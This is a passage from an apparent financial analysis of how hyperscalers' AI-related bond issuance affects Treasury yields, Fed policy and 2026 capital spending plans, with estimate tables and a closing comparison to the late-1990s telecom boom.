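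Microsoft's spreads also look less alarming when compared with earlier years. In October it paid 65 basis points over Treasuries to borrow for ten years, compared with 85 in 2017, when its lenders had far fewer questions about AI. The 30 or 40 basis points that Amazon paid on its shorter bonds in 2025 may have been unusually low.

Many investors compare the AI boom with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when companies borrowed to build networks before they had enough customers. In July, TrendForce found that capital spending at some of those telecom companies had reached 150 or even 200 percent of operating cash flow, and it expected about 94 percent for the big cloud companies in 2026. Alphabet and Oracle were above 120 percent in their latest quarters. Both are still far more profitable than most telecom builders were, but their cash flow covers less of their capital spending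 than lenders expected in the summer.

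## Whether AI borrowing pushes interest rates up

Lenders use Treasury yields to price hyperscalers' bonds, and the hyperscalers now borrow so much that they may be pushing those yields up. If so, their AI spending raises borrowing costs for themselves, homebuyers and the US government.

AI borrowing could push interest rates up in three ways. AI companies may sell so many long-term bonds that investors demand a higher yield on all long bonds, including Treasuries. A long investment boom may raise the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. AI spending may also add to demand and inflation, which would lead the Fed to raise its rate. The difference matters to a company that plans to borrow for years, because the effect of a bond sale could fade within days, while a higher neutral rate could last for decades.

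### Competing with the Treasury for buyers

In September Warsh told reporters that "the competition for capital is real" and that it partly explained the rise in yields (Roytburg). Investors had been arguing about this all summer. "Crowding out" normally means that a government borrows so much that companies have to pay more to borrow. Jurrien Timmer of the fund manager Fidelity used the term "reverse crowding out" to describe AI companies taking buyers from the Treasury (Ma 2026, *AI hyperscalers issuing a flood of bonds are 'reverse crowding out'*).

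Yardeni reasoned that companies selling far more bonds than usual normally have to offer a wider spread over Treasuries to find enough buyers. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* reported that US investment-grade companies sold about $1.36 trillion of bonds from January to July, 27 percent more than a year earlier. Yet the average spread hardly moved. Yardeni concluded that Treasury yields had risen instead, because money that went into corporate bonds did not go into Treasuries. Over the previous 12 months, private foreign investors had put a net $390 billion into US corporate bonds and $329 billion into Treasury notes and bonds.

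The narrow average spread is weaker evidence than it looks. If companies sell far more bonds while the supply of Treasuries grows normally, corporate bonds should become cheaper compared with Treasuries, and spreads should widen. Narrow spreads fit better with the government also borrowing heavily. Spreads did widen on the hyperscalers' own bonds, which made up much of the new supply. The foreign purchases also don't show that those investors would otherwise have bought Treasuries. Yulia Alekseeva of MissionSquare Investments thinks corporate bonds are adding to long-term yields, but told Axios that the corporate market isn't deep enough for investors to abandon Treasuries altogether.

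The argument is more convincing for very long bonds. Of the bonds hyperscalers sold in 2025 and 2026, 41 percent had terms beyond 15 years, compared with 16 percent for a broad index of US corporate bonds, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026). Pension funds and insurers buy long bonds to match payments they will owe decades from now, and a thirty-year Amazon bond serves that purpose about as well as a thirty-year Treasury. Other buyers want only the credit spread, the extra yield a corporate bond pays over a Treasury. A bank that buys the Amazon bond for this reason may sell a Treasury of the same length to offset losses from a general rise in yields. One bond sale can therefore both draw buyers away from Treasuries and lead other investors to sell them.

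Banks cut their holdings of long Treasuries by 12 percent in 2026 and raised their holdings of investment-grade corporate bonds by 9 percent, according to BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* (2026). Since April, the Treasury has also paid slightly higher yields at its thirty-year auctions than traders expected just beforehand. But investment managers increased their Treasury holdings by more than half, from a smaller base, and the number of bids at auctions stayed within its normal range. BNY calls the overall effect on Treasury demand modest.

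Floating-rate loans can also add to the pressure, through swaps. A data center owner that borrows from a private lender at a floating rate may sign a swap to pay a fixed rate instead. The bank on the other side of the swap then receives fixed payments for years, much as if it had bought a long bond. It will usually want to offset the risk that rates rise, for instance by selling Treasuries. De Vere and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that swaps of this kind had the same effect in late 2025 as selling $50 billion or more of ten-year bonds. For comparison, the Treasury sold $540 billion of ten-year notes in the year to June, or about $135 billion a quarter.

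The type of company that borrows matters too. Banks generally use swaps to turn their fixed-rate bonds into floating-rate debt, which takes back much of the long-term risk that those bonds added to the market. Amazon usually keeps its fixed rate, so if it sells a bond and a bank therefore sells one fewer, total borrowing stays the same but investors hold more of that risk. Other companies have had the opposite effect by relying less on long bonds. Karoui calculated that, excluding the hyperscalers, thirty-year bonds made up less than 10 percent of investment-grade sales by late May, the lowest share in several years. Some of the hyperscalers' long bonds have replaced long bonds that other companies might have sold.

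### AI borrowing compared with government borrowing

Morgan Stanley expects AI-related borrowing worldwide to approach $570 billion in 2026. The federal deficit will be about $1.9 trillion, according to *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026), and the Treasury has to borrow roughly that much beyond replacing old debt. AI borrowing would equal about 30 percent of that amount.

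That comparison is rough. The $570 billion includes debt in other currencies, which competes less directly with Treasuries, and borrowing that replaces old debt, although this matters little for the hyperscalers because they have few bonds maturing soon. But the forecast may also be too low, unless the two banks count different things, because Goldman Sachs had already counted $489 billion of AI-related debt by late August, according to Pound Sterling Live (2026).

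The length of the bonds matters as much as the amount borrowed. When yields rise, $100 of thirty-year bonds lose about as much value as $186 of ten-year bonds, if both pay 5 percent coupons. Analysts therefore convert bonds of different lengths into "ten-year equivalents" so that they can add up the interest rate risk.

The table compares several estimates. Srini Ramaswamy, one of De Vere's co-authors, gave Reuters an updated figure in June (*AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market*). AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, published its count in November, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026). The Japanese bank Nomura's figure comes from *AI borrowing is getting so big it's pushing Treasury yields higher* (Mark, 2026).

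| Estimate by | AI borrowing | Government borrowing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas Fed economists, forecast for 2026 | up to $360bn in ten-year equivalents | all Treasury sales, in ten-year equivalents | about 13% |
| Ramaswamy, June | AI-related debt, adjusted for length | all Treasury sales, adjusted for length | about 15% |
| AMRO, January–September | $160bn of dollar bonds from the five hyperscalers | $800bn of 10-, 20- and 30-year Treasuries | about 20% |
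| Nomura, August | technology companies' borrowing | Treasury bond sales | 25% |
| Morgan Stanley, forecast for 2026 | $570bn worldwide | $1.9tn deficit | about 30% |

AMRO's ratio is higher than the Dallas Fed economists' partly because it leaves out shorter Treasuries, which carry less risk per dollar but which the government sells in huge amounts. The government is by far the larger borrower on every measure, but AI borrowing has grown much faster. Nomura's ratio was five times that of a year earlier, and a sudden change in supply is more likely to move yields than a large supply that investors have long expected. In dollars, the Treasury market was still growing faster than the whole corporate bond market in September, according to a Financial Times chart reproduced in *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026).

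### How much AI bonds have added to yields

Nomura's 25 percent figure compares amounts of debt and does not measure their effect on yields. Mark also cites Bank of America, which estimated that corporate borrowing had added about 0.3 percentage points to the ten-year Treasury yield in 2026. Mark does not explain how the bank reached this estimate, which covers the surge in all corporate bond sales, of which AI is only a part.

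When investment-grade sales passed $1.5 trillion in late summer, they were up 27 percent, or about $320 billion, over 2025. The five hyperscalers sold $160 billion of dollar bonds by the end of September, compared with about $20 billion in the first eight months of 2025. By a rough calculation, they account for a bit over 40 percent of the increase, and a proportional share of Bank of America's estimate would be about 0.13 points. Their bonds have longer maturities than average, which would raise that share.

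The Dutch bank ING's estimate was much smaller. At the start of October, its strategists attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They attributed 25 percent of that fifth to AI debt and 70 percent to investors' hopes for faster productivity growth. If those shares held for the 0.61-point rise in the ten-year yield between June 22 and October 15, AI would account for about 0.12 points of the rise, including about 0.03 points from AI debt.

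AMRO's economists Leilei Lu and Fan (Dora) Xia tried to measure the effect directly. Using daily market data from January 2023 to October 2026, they compared days on which a hyperscaler announced a bond sale with other days. They excluded two announcements that coincided with major economic data and two Microsoft bond exchanges, which left 14 sales. The ten-year yield rose by an average of 3.8 basis points more on announcement days than on other days, and real yields accounted for 3.1 of those points. In a separate breakdown of the yield, the term premium rose by 2.5 points. Neither expected inflation nor the expected path of short-term rates changed by a statistically significant amount.

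Fourteen days is a small sample, so if the ten-year yield typically moves 6 basis points in a day, the true average increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 6.9 basis points. A more serious difficulty is telling how much of each increase remains a week later. If every increase were permanent, the 14 sales would have added 53 basis points to the ten-year yield, a very large effect, but if the increases faded, the sales would have added almost nothing. Newsroom America reports that the AMRO economists cited BIS research suggesting that the effect is short-lived.

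The effect could plausibly fade because buyers and banks sell Treasuries to protect themselves while a deal is under way, and some buy them back afterwards. But investors also expect many large bond sales in advance, so part of the effect may come before the announcement, and the study would miss it. Fourteen sales are too few to measure the lasting effect precisely, but 0.03 to 0.13 percentage points looks more believable than half a point.

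The ten-year Treasury yield was lower in early November than in mid-October, even though four of the hyperscalers were selling more than $50 billion of bonds around that time. The bond sales may have kept the yield from falling further, but other news clearly had a larger effect.

### The objections

Karoui thinks the effect of AI debt on Treasury yields is overstated. Between February 27, the last business day before the war in Iran, and May 27, the ten-year yield rose by about 51 basis points. In a model from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, higher expected Fed rates accounted for 38 of those points and the term premium for only 13. Since an oversupply of long bonds should show up in the term premium, AI debt could explain only about a quarter of the rise in the yield, even if it caused the whole increase in the premium.

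This is good evidence about the spring, but it stops before SpaceX, Nvidia, Amazon and Alphabet each sold $25 billion of bonds between June and August. Karoui also expected pressure from AI debt to build slowly over several years, so a small effect by May does not rule out a larger one later. AI could also have contributed to the 38 basis points without any bond sales, if investors expected the Fed to raise rates partly because AI investment was overheating the economy.

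MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) makes a different objection. A bond competes most directly with Treasuries when investors regard it as nearly as safe, as they did Amazon's three-year bonds when those yielded 30 basis points more than Treasuries. As spreads on hyperscaler bonds have widened toward those of ordinary companies, investors who want a safe asset have less reason to buy them instead of Treasuries. The wider spread also gives buyers some of the extra return they want, so Treasury yields have to rise less.

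A comparison on Advisor Perspectives (2026) supports the idea that some of the effect of AI borrowing has shown up in spreads. Hyperscalers' dollar bonds were more volatile than their euro bonds. Doubts about the companies should have affected both markets, so the difference probably reflects the much larger supply of dollar bonds.

MSCI still accepts that the amount of hyperscaler debt could raise yields on all bonds, and that some investors, such as funds that follow an index of both Treasuries and corporate bonds, treat the two as direct competitors. But it also says hedging costs could limit future borrowing. Banks that deal with a hyperscaler buy credit default swaps to stay within their caps on exposure to one company, and the price of those swaps has risen even faster than bond spreads.

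Then there is the federal deficit, which Warsh left out in September. Roytburg reports that Warsh did not address a question about it and takes the view that the Fed should leave budgets to Congress. For Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, the deficit is the main cause, and blaming AI is popular in Washington because it distracts from the budget. Brooks's evidence comes from an accounting identity:

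household surplus + business surplus + government surplus = current account balance

A sector that invests more than it saves runs a deficit and has to draw on the savings of other sectors or foreigners. During the technology boom around 2000, nonfinancial companies switched from net saving to net borrowing, and for a few years their deficit was as large as the country's current account deficit. In the first quarter of 2026, nonfinancial companies were still net savers, and the government was the sector drawing on others' savings.

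The identity shows convincingly that the government is the larger drain, but it is weaker evidence about AI than Brooks suggests. The data end in March, before free cash flow turned negative at Alphabet and Meta. Companies can also push up interest rates while remaining net savers. If their combined surplus shrinks from $500 billion to $300 billion, they have $200 billion less to lend to everyone else. The identity also doesn't account for the length of the debt. A company that sells $10 billion of thirty-year bonds and keeps the money in three-month Treasury bills has no net borrowing, but investors have another $10 billion of thirty-year bonds to hold.

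A deficit of about 6 percent of GDP can explain why yields are high, but not why they rose so quickly in one summer, unless some news made investors more worried about it. The Treasury's bond buybacks in August may have been such news. Many investors, including Brooks, saw them as an attempt to hold yields down artificially.

Yields also rose in countries whose companies borrow little for AI. Yardeni QuickTakes' *AI-Led Economic Boom Driving Yields Higher In US* reports that ten-year yields have risen almost everywhere since the start of 2026, and fastest among developed economies in Japan, where the central bank is raising rates. Higher yields at home give Japanese investors less reason to buy Treasuries. Al Cattermole of Mirabaud Asset Management told Robertson that defense, energy security and infrastructure matter more than AI in Europe. Investors move money between countries, so American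 AI debt could have raised some of these yields too, but it seems unlikely to be the main cause of the rise in Japan.

### What would separate the causes

The best-known evidence for the AI explanation is that real yields rose while expected inflation stayed fairly steady. Jonathan Hill of Barclays told Reuters in June that this pattern is consistent with an AI boom that raises demand for capital now and may ease inflation later. By mid-August the real yield on thirty-year Treasuries was around 3 percent, close to an 18-year high, according to Robertson.

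This counts against an ordinary inflation scare, in which long-term inflation expectations would jump. It does much less to single out AI. Heavy government borrowing raises real yields as well, and so does a Fed that investors expect to be tougher. Telling these apart requires more detail:

| Suspected main cause | Expected inflation | Expected Fed rate | Term premium | Another sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
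| Too many long AI bonds | little change | little change | higher | Treasury yields fall compared with swap rates |
| Government deficits | little change at first | little change | higher | Treasury yields rise compared with swap rates |
| Higher neutral rate | little change | higher for decades | little change | yields rise on good productivity news |
| Strong economy, tighter Fed | perhaps higher | higher for a few years | little change | two-year yields rise most |
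| Oil shock | higher in the short run | probably higher | perhaps higher | yields follow the oil price |

Swap rates help distinguish two causes of higher interest rates that otherwise look alike. A swap rate is the fixed rate that a bank will exchange for floating payments over a set period, such as thirty years. When the Treasury sells more bonds, Treasury prices fall, so their yields rise relative to swap rates. When data center owners use swaps to fix the rates on their loans, they push up swap rates first.

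De Vere and colleagues looked for this difference. They found that the gap between ten- and thirty-year yields had become more sensitive to the term premium, as it should when any borrower adds long-term debt. The gap between thirty-year Treasury yields and swap rates had become less sensitive to the premium on two of three measures, and slightly more sensitive on the third. They would expect this pattern if part of the new supply of debt came from AI and not from the government. But they published the result in February, so it doesn't cover the summer, and repeating the test with newer data would be much more informative.

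Lloyds Bank found that over periods of 20 days or more, spreads on long hyperscaler bonds tended to move before long-term real interest rates did, according to Pound Sterling Live. Lloyds took this as a sign that AI's demand for capital is influencing government bonds. But spreads and rates could equally both be reacting to news about AI spending, with spreads reacting sooner.

### AI and the neutral rate

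If companies find many more projects worth building and saving does not rise, the interest rate that balances saving and investment goes up. Economists call this rate, adjusted for inflation, the neutral rate or r-star, and they can only estimate it. People who expect AI to make them richer may also save less today, which would push the rate up further.

By May, the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, and Barclays had concluded that AI was likely to raise the neutral rate, according to a Reuters column by Mike Dolan. Some Fed officials had reached a similar view earlier. Bloomberg's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026) quotes Fed governor Michael Barr, who said in February that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". Fed vice chair Philip Jefferson had made a related argument about lasting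 productivity gains earlier that month.

Supporters of this view can see higher yields as good news. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank told Yasmin in August that bond investors might be expecting a better period for productivity. ING's strategists noted that the real yield on ten-year Treasuries was about 2.9 percent in October, compared with the 4 percent it reached during the dot-com boom, and thought the case for faster productivity growth was arguably stronger this time.

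However, market reactions to AI progress suggest the opposite. PIMCO examined the 43 days since January 2023 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released an important new model. It used the inflation-adjusted interest rate that markets imply for a five-year period starting five years ahead, because any temporary boom or slump should have passed by then. That rate rose by roughly one percentage point over the whole period, but fell by a total of about one point on the 43 release days. It therefore rose by about two points on all other days combined.

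Chance doesn't explain the fall very well. If the rate typically moves 6 basis points a day, the moves on 43 randomly chosen days would usually add up to less than 80 basis points in either direction. PIMCO suggests that new models make people worry about their jobs, so they save more and want safe assets. It estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields on those days came from the term premium, which fits that explanation.

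Faster growth could also lower yields by improving the government's finances, because tax revenue rises with the size of the economy while much government spending does not. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra percentage point of growth would raise the debt's fundamental value, which depends on tax revenue and spending, by 108 percent. A point less would lower it by 87 percent. The price of a Treasury bond can't double like this, since its payments are fixed. But investors who worry less about the government's ability to pay, or about inflation eroding those payments, may accept a lower term premium.

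The release-day results and the AMRO results may both be right, because investors learn different things on the two sets of days. A new model gives them some information about what AI can do and whose jobs it might affect, while a $25 billion bond sale shows how much money AI companies need. PIMCO's method also measures only surprises, so if investors expected an excellent model and got a merely good one, yields could fall even if AI was raising the neutral rate overall.

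Who receives the income from AI could also matter. Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard found that estimates of the neutral rate have closely followed workers' share of national income. If AI profits go mainly to wealthy shareholders, who save much of what they receive, the extra saving could pay for much of the investment without higher rates. Workers' share was still falling in May, but Perkins expects workers to win back a larger share, partly through politics. If they don't, Perkins wrote, the talk of permanently higher bond yields "is probably wrong".

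### How the Fed weighs AI

The timing of AI's effects on prices is a problem for the Fed. A company that builds a data center buys equipment and hires electricians this year, which adds to demand and can raise prices. The computing power may let other businesses produce more with the same number of workers, which would hold prices down, but that may take several years.

At the June meeting, most Fed policymakers were more concerned about the near term. They said that growth beyond what the economy could sustain, "owing in part to strong AI business investment", could make inflation more persistent, according to Newsquawk (2026). Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026) reports that another group at the meeting was more confident that falling energy prices would calm inflation. But by late October, Warsh reported that energy prices had risen again in recent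 weeks.

Warsh has argued both sides. In his August speech at Jackson Hole, he described AI as "a new factor of production". Ashok Bhatia's team at the asset manager Neuberger took this to mean that the Fed would be less likely to raise rates to offset AI investment, according to Trustnet. Richard Clarida, a former Fed vice chair who advises PIMCO, read the same speech as preparing for a rate increase in September, which the Fed then made.

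In September Warsh cited strong productivity growth and robust investment as evidence of a stronger economy, and he also cited loose financial conditions. Roytburg points out that these are reasons to raise rates, even though Warsh also expects AI to lower inflation eventually. In October Warsh added that the economy seemed to have grown faster in the third quarter than in the first half of the year. According to the Federal Reserve, consumer spending was probably growing by more than 3 percent and business investment at about a double-digit pace, led by high technology. Capital spending was a historically high share of GDP, and Warsh said these trends "bear watching", but most of the committee voted to wait.

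Strong productivity does not necessarily justify lower rates, because it may also raise the neutral rate. If the neutral rate is 1 percent after inflation, and inflation is at the Fed's 2 percent goal, a Fed rate of about 3.9 percent is 0.9 points above neutral and slows the economy. If AI raises the after-inflation neutral rate to 1.5 percent, the same Fed rate is only 0.4 points above neutral. The Fed would have to raise its rate by half a point to slow the economy as much as before.

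Nobody can observe the neutral rate, so officials may disagree about whether their current policy is tight at all. The answer also depends on which measure of inflation they use. The Fed's rate is about zero after subtracting the 3.8 percent rise in consumer prices over the year to August, but nearly 2 percent after subtracting the roughly 2.1 percent a year that bond investors demand as compensation for future inflation.

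In June Warsh announced five Fed task forces, one of them on productivity and jobs, including the effects of AI, according to the Federal Reserve's *FOMC Press Conference, June 17, 2026* (2026). In September he said the work on AI was due by the end of the year and would cover the implications for future policy. The work might help officials agree on a view of AI, but it can't make the productivity gains arrive sooner.

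Economists at the consulting firm EY warned that the September rate increase could hurt parts of the economy that already struggle with high rates, while doing little to slow AI investment beyond making a stock market correction more likely. Torsten Slok's evidence that data center construction kept growing through the 2022 rate increases supports their point about AI investment. Brooks, who opposes the increases, has another reason for doubt, because a higher Fed rate does not shrink the deficit and makes the government's own borrowing more expensive.

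The Fed can argue that it does not need to slow AI investment in particular. Its goal is stable prices across the economy, and if data centers use more workers and materials, it can hold down total demand by slowing housing, car sales and smaller businesses. This can work, but it means that some families can't afford a mortgage because the Fed is offsetting demand from data centers. If AI spending is also less sensitive to rates than spending used to be, the Fed may have to raise rates further to get the same result.

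Traders at Goldman Sachs doubted that the Fed was the main issue. In a note that Pound Sterling Live quotes, they called high rates "increasingly a supply problem", because huge deficits and AI investment both needed funding. They thought the Fed might eventually have to raise short-term rates to bring long-term yields down, even as the economy weakened. That would work only if the higher short-term rates reassured investors about inflation, since they would not reduce the number of bonds for sale.

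### Whether the loop feeds on itself

The hyperscalers seem to respond only weakly to higher yields, which normally limit borrowing because some companies decide that a project is no longer worth the cost. Ma reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent has called much corporate borrowing "almost yield-agnostic" because the companies expect such high returns from AI. TwentyFour Asset Management observed that the Treasury expanded its buybacks within a day of thirty-year yields reaching their highest level since 2007, while the hyperscalers changed nothing after a comparable rise in their own borrowing costs.

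The companies would also bear only a small part of any increase in borrowing costs they cause. If their bonds have raised long-term yields by 0.13 percentage points, the higher of the two estimates, they would pay an extra $390 million a year on $300 billion of new bonds. The government would pay an extra $2.5 billion a year on $1.9 trillion of new debt if its rate rose by the same amount. Its actual cost would be lower at first because some of its borrowing is shorter-term, but refinancing old debt at higher rates would add to it.

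The government's side of the loop is more likely to build on itself. As Hill explained to Reuters, higher yields increase the interest the government owes, which forces it to sell more bonds, which can push yields higher again. On these numbers, AI borrowing would add $2.5 billion of interest, a little over 0.1% of a $1.9 trillion deficit, so the process would be slow unless yields also rose for other reasons.

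High yields can also make it easier for AI companies to borrow. Hyperscalers owe only about 4 percent of all investment-grade debt but have sold a third of the bonds with terms of thirty years or more, according to BNY's *Hyperscaler credit*. Those bonds offer some of the highest yields in the investment-grade market, and an insurer looking for a particular total yield may buy more of them when Treasury yields rise. In a note that Robertson quotes, Matt King of the research firm Satori Insights expects real yields to keep rising "until they choke off the borrowing which has been driving them".

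## Whether higher rates have slowed AI spending

The hyperscalers' AI spending plans grew slightly while interest rates rose. The ten-year Treasury yield went from 4.49 percent on June 22 to 5.07 percent on December 3, and the Fed raised its rate in September. If rates now controlled AI spending, the companies should have cut their plans, delayed projects or changed how they paid for them. They did change how they paid, but much of that change began before June.

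### Spending plans before and after the summer

The table shows each company's planned capex for 2026. Most of the July and October figures come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Oracle's plan covers its financial year, and the company has not reported results since September.

| Company | Before June | After second-quarter results | After third-quarter results | Outlook for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
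| Amazon | about $200bn (February) | $220bn | $220bn | "meaningfully more" |
| Alphabet | $180–190bn (April) | $195–205bn | $195–205bn | a significant increase |
| Meta | $115–135bn (January) | $130–145bn | $135–145bn | – |
| Microsoft | about $190bn (April) | about $175bn | about $170bn | growth in the year to June 2027 |
| Oracle, year to May 2027 | – | $90–95bn | – | – |

An accounting change produced $15 billion of the $20 billion cut that Microsoft appeared to make in capex while rates were rising. In July Microsoft began to assume that its data centers last 25 years instead of 15. A 15-year lease now covers only 60 percent of a building's assumed life, so Microsoft counts it as ordinary rent instead of capex, although it still gets the building and pays for it.

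The other $5 billion went in October because outside suppliers were late delivering computing capacity. Finance chief Amy Hood said Microsoft still had more demand than it could meet, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

With the $15 billion added back, the combined spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft grew 6 percent, from about $700 billion before June to about $745 billion in October, measured at the midpoint of each range. Some of the increase may have come before June, since Meta's first figure dates from January.

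Higher prices account for much of the increase. Amazon added $20 billion in July because memory chips had become more expensive, according to Fortune (2026). In April, Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its plan to higher component prices. The companies may therefore be buying little more equipment than they planned in the spring.

Amazon's response to higher memory prices also suggests that higher interest rates are unlikely to make it cancel much spending. When memory prices rose, it accepted a 10 percent larger budget rather than buy less. A rise of 0.6 percentage points in the cost of capital would have a smaller effect, adding only about 2.4 percent to the income that a typical mix of chips and buildings has to earn.

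Plans for 2027 have held up too. In April, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, forecast that capex would "significantly increase" in 2027 because of strong demand from customers and from Alphabet's own products (*2026 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2026). She gave almost the same forecast in October (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, about 37 percent more than in 2026. That is roughly half of this year's growth rate, but growth would probably slow from such a high level even if rates were falling.

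The companies have not yet completed their planned spending for 2026. Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September. To meet its October plan, it needs to spend at least $49 billion in the fourth quarter, 40 percent more than in the third. If it spends less, the plan will have overstated its spending.

Shareholders have objected more strongly than lenders. Alphabet's shares fell 7 percent in July after it raised its spending plan, according to Semafor's *Alphabet's free cash flow turns negative* (2026). Alphabet did not lower the plan in response. Its shares fell almost 13 percent on October 29, the worst trading day in the company's history, as Chittum reported. Slower growth in search advertising contributed to the October fall, so it was not only a reaction to AI spending.

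### Why orders react late

Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, Xinhua reported in November. This shows that chip spending was still growing fast in the autumn, but it is weak evidence about the effect of rates, because customers order AI chips months ahead and Nvidia generally records the revenue when it delivers them. If a customer cut its new orders in October, the cut might not reduce Nvidia's revenue until well into 2027.

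Some commitments run much longer, and a rise in yields over one summer cannot undo contracts that Alphabet has already signed. Of the company's $1.08 trillion of commitments at the end of September, $924 billion was for future purchases, according to Fitzgerald. That equals more than four years of capex at the 2026 pace, although it also includes energy and inventory.

Shortages can also hide the effect of higher rates. Suppose a company wants 120,000 chips but its suppliers can deliver only 100,000. If higher rates reduce the number it wants to 110,000, it still buys 100,000, so its spending stays the same and only the waiting list gets shorter.

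The hyperscalers appear to be in that position. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that the company would be short of capacity in 2026 and 2027, Fortune reported. Executives have an interest in describing demand as strong, but their companies' sales support the claim. In the third quarter, cloud revenue grew 39 percent at Amazon and 103 percent at Alphabet, and revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew 48 percent.

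The weaker demand in these results was for advertising. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter to 12 percent in the third, and Amazon's advertising sales missed forecasts. Advertising helps pay for the data centers, so if it brings in less cash, Alphabet and Amazon will need more from investors, and their plans will depend more on what that money costs.

### Delays and their causes

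There is little public evidence that higher rates alone have delayed or stopped projects. The most likely cases involve companies with weaker credit, but even in those cases, financing problems are hard to separate from other problems.

Late deliveries to Microsoft are a good example. A supplier can be late because it lacks a power connection, chips or a finished building, or because it can't raise money. Specialist cloud companies borrow at much higher rates than Microsoft does, so a financing problem at one of them could delay deliveries to Microsoft even if Microsoft's own borrowing costs didn't change. Hood's explanation leaves that possibility open but rules out weak demand.

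The case for a financing problem is stronger at Oracle. The company pays 8 percent or more on its new long bonds, and it has limited how much it will raise because investors are worried. So far this has shifted costs to customers more than it has reduced how much Oracle builds, since some customers now prepay or bring their own hardware. The Straits Times reported in October that Oracle's New Mexico site may be delayed, but the cause is less clear, because a project that size also needs permits, a large power supply and many chips, and any of these could hold it up.

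CoreWeave's bonds fell below 80 cents on the dollar in October. Borrowing at 15 percent would rule out many projects that have no signed customer. But the low bond price does not mean that CoreWeave has cancelled any data centers, and it can still expand if lenders accept its customers' contracts as security.

Smaller developers have fewer alternatives, because they borrow most of the cost of a building. Warsh's October remarks suggest lenders had become choosier. According to the Federal Reserve, credit had tightened for some businesses since the September increase, and investors were "becoming somewhat more discerning in their capital allocations". Business investment overall was still growing at about a double-digit pace, so any projects lenders turned down were too few to show in the total.

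A lender may reject a data center loan because the site has no power connection or because local voters want to limit data centers. The developer can then truthfully report that it failed to get financing, even though money wasn't the original problem. One test is whether the project goes ahead once a stronger company guarantees the debt, as Google did for TeraWulf. If it does, credit was probably the obstacle, because a guarantee can't supply electricity or a permit.

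### Changes in funding

| Change | Amount | When it began | Effect on debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet sells shares | $80bn planned | announced June 1 | replaces it |
| Alphabet stops buybacks | about $14bn a quarter | January–March | replaces it |
| Oracle sells shares | about $30bn | by November | replaces it |
| Meta leases sites it partly owns | about $33bn from others | before and during 2026 | moves much of it elsewhere |
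| Anthropic sells shares | about $81bn | November | replaces possible borrowing by Anthropic |

Alphabet's share sale is the largest of these changes at any hyperscaler, but it can't have been a response to the summer's rise in yields, because Alphabet announced it two weeks before Warsh's first meeting. Bloomberg's *Alphabet to Raise $80 Billion in Equity for AI Spending* (2026) reports that Alphabet planned to sell $40 billion of shares gradually on the open market and $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. The remaining $30 billion was to come from ordinary shares and mandatory convertible preferred stock, which normally pays a fixed dividend for a few years and then turns into ordinary shares. Unlike with a bond, Alphabet never has to repay this money.

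About $30 billion of the $80 billion is meant to cover taxes that fall due when employees receive their shares, not data centers, according to Pulse 2.0's *Alphabet Raises $80 Billion To Expand AI Infrastructure And Compute Capacity*. Alphabet would otherwise need other cash for this, so this part also reduces its need to borrow.

Buybacks stopped even earlier. By the end of September, Alphabet had gone three straight quarters without buying back shares, and at its earlier pace it would have spent about $42 billion on them in that time. Meta had stopped its buybacks by October 2025. Both companies made these changes because capex was using up their cash, and they would probably have done the same if interest rates had been lower.

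Oracle's share sales are better evidence of pressure from lenders. A company that could borrow at Microsoft's rates would have had much less reason to sell shares at an 11 percent discount, as Oracle did in November. The pressure came mostly from Oracle's credit spread rather than Treasury yields.

Leasing data centers through separate companies still involves borrowing, but those companies take on the debt. Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, so its share is about $8 billion. Partners and lenders provide the other $33 billion, and Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029.

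Anthropic, the developer of Claude, raised about $81 billion in its November share offering, according to the Associated Press. Its prospectus shows that it has committed to buy at least $389.9 billion of computing regardless of how much it uses, including at least $110 billion from Amazon through April 2036 (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*). The money raised would cover about a fifth of those commitments if Anthropic spent all of it on computing.

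The offering makes Anthropic, an important Amazon customer, better able to pay. It does little to reduce Amazon's borrowing in the meantime, because Amazon has to build much of the capacity before Anthropic pays for it.

The industry still relies on debt despite its share sales. The Straits Times reported in October that Goldman Sachs expects technology companies to borrow $1.2 trillion in 2027. The forecast assumes that lenders will provide far more money next year, at yields well above those of early 2026.

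### The telecom boom and bust

US telecommunications companies went through a similar boom after a 1996 law opened their markets to more competition. New carriers borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, and the Fed then raised rates much further than it has in 2026.

| Year | Fed's target rate at year-end | Telecom industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 4.75% | rapid building |
| 1999 | 5.5% | rapid building |
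| 2000 | 6.5% | spending reaches its peak |
| 2001 | 1.75% | spending falls and many new carriers fail |
| 2002 | 1.25% | Global Crossing and WorldCom file for bankruptcy |

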